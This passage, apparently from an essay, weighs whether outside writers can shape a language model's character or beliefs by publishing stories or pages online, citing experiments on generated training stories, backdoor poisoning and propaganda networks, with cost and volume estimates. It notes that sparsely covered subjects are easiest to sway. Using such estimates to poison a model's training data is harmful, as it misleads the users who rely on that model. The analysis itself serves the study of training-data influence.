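An AI's general character is different because many other documents describe it. If *n* new documents join *m* that portray AIs in other ways, the new ones make up *n*/(*n* + *m*) of the total. A thousand new stories added to 99,000 others make up 1%. If the developer collects ten times as much web text and the number of other stories grows with it, that share falls to about 0.1%. Post-training then dilutes the new stories' influence further.

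Silverbook's being with an invented name lies between these cases. The name is rare, so a model could learn what the being is like without much competition from other text. But the being's character also has to affect the assistant. A writer who avoids AI, about which much has already been written, gets a clearer association but a weaker link to the model's own behaviour.

The number of documents matters for facts too. If only three pages on the web discuss an unusual safety proposal, a fourth might noticeably affect a model's answers about it. Souly and colleagues didn't test this; they studied backdoors, which are easier to measure than opinions. Still, their results suggest that an outside writer is most likely to influence a model on a subject with little other text.

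### Publishing stories and choosing to train on them

An outside publisher would need to get 59 billion tokens into Olmo 3's pretraining data to match the 1% share that generated stories had in the experiments by Tice and colleagues. Generating that much text would cost only about $30,000 at the price they paid. But it would take around 80 million documents of the average length they used, more than 20 times as many as the Pravda network published in 2024. The documents would all have to be online, be collected by a crawler and pass filters whose designers don't want the web to fill up with generated text.

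A developer who wants those stories can skip all of this. She can add them late in training, when far fewer are needed. She can remove stories that conflict with the message, connect the character to the assistant and choose sample conversations that reinforce it. She can also test the finished model and change the training mixture if the stories do harm. An outsider controls none of these choices. A later team that has never heard of the stories could also undo their effect with a few hundred contrary examples.

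The experiments with generated stories therefore show what developers can do to a model, but they are weak evidence of what happens when someone floods the web. The propaganda studies are better evidence of what outsiders can do, but they measured answers and citations about politics, not how a model acts when it could deceive someone. No audit has followed reassuring stories from a public website into a commercial model and then measured how the model behaves. A few thousand such stories would probably have too small an effect on a model's character to detect, given the filters, the competing text and the later training.

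Governments have more influence because they can publish for decades and suppress the alternatives. Silverbook can do neither, but Tice and colleagues tested his stories by training a model on them directly. An outsider with a good collection of stories would probably do better to offer it to a developer, with evidence that it works, than to wait for a crawler to find it.
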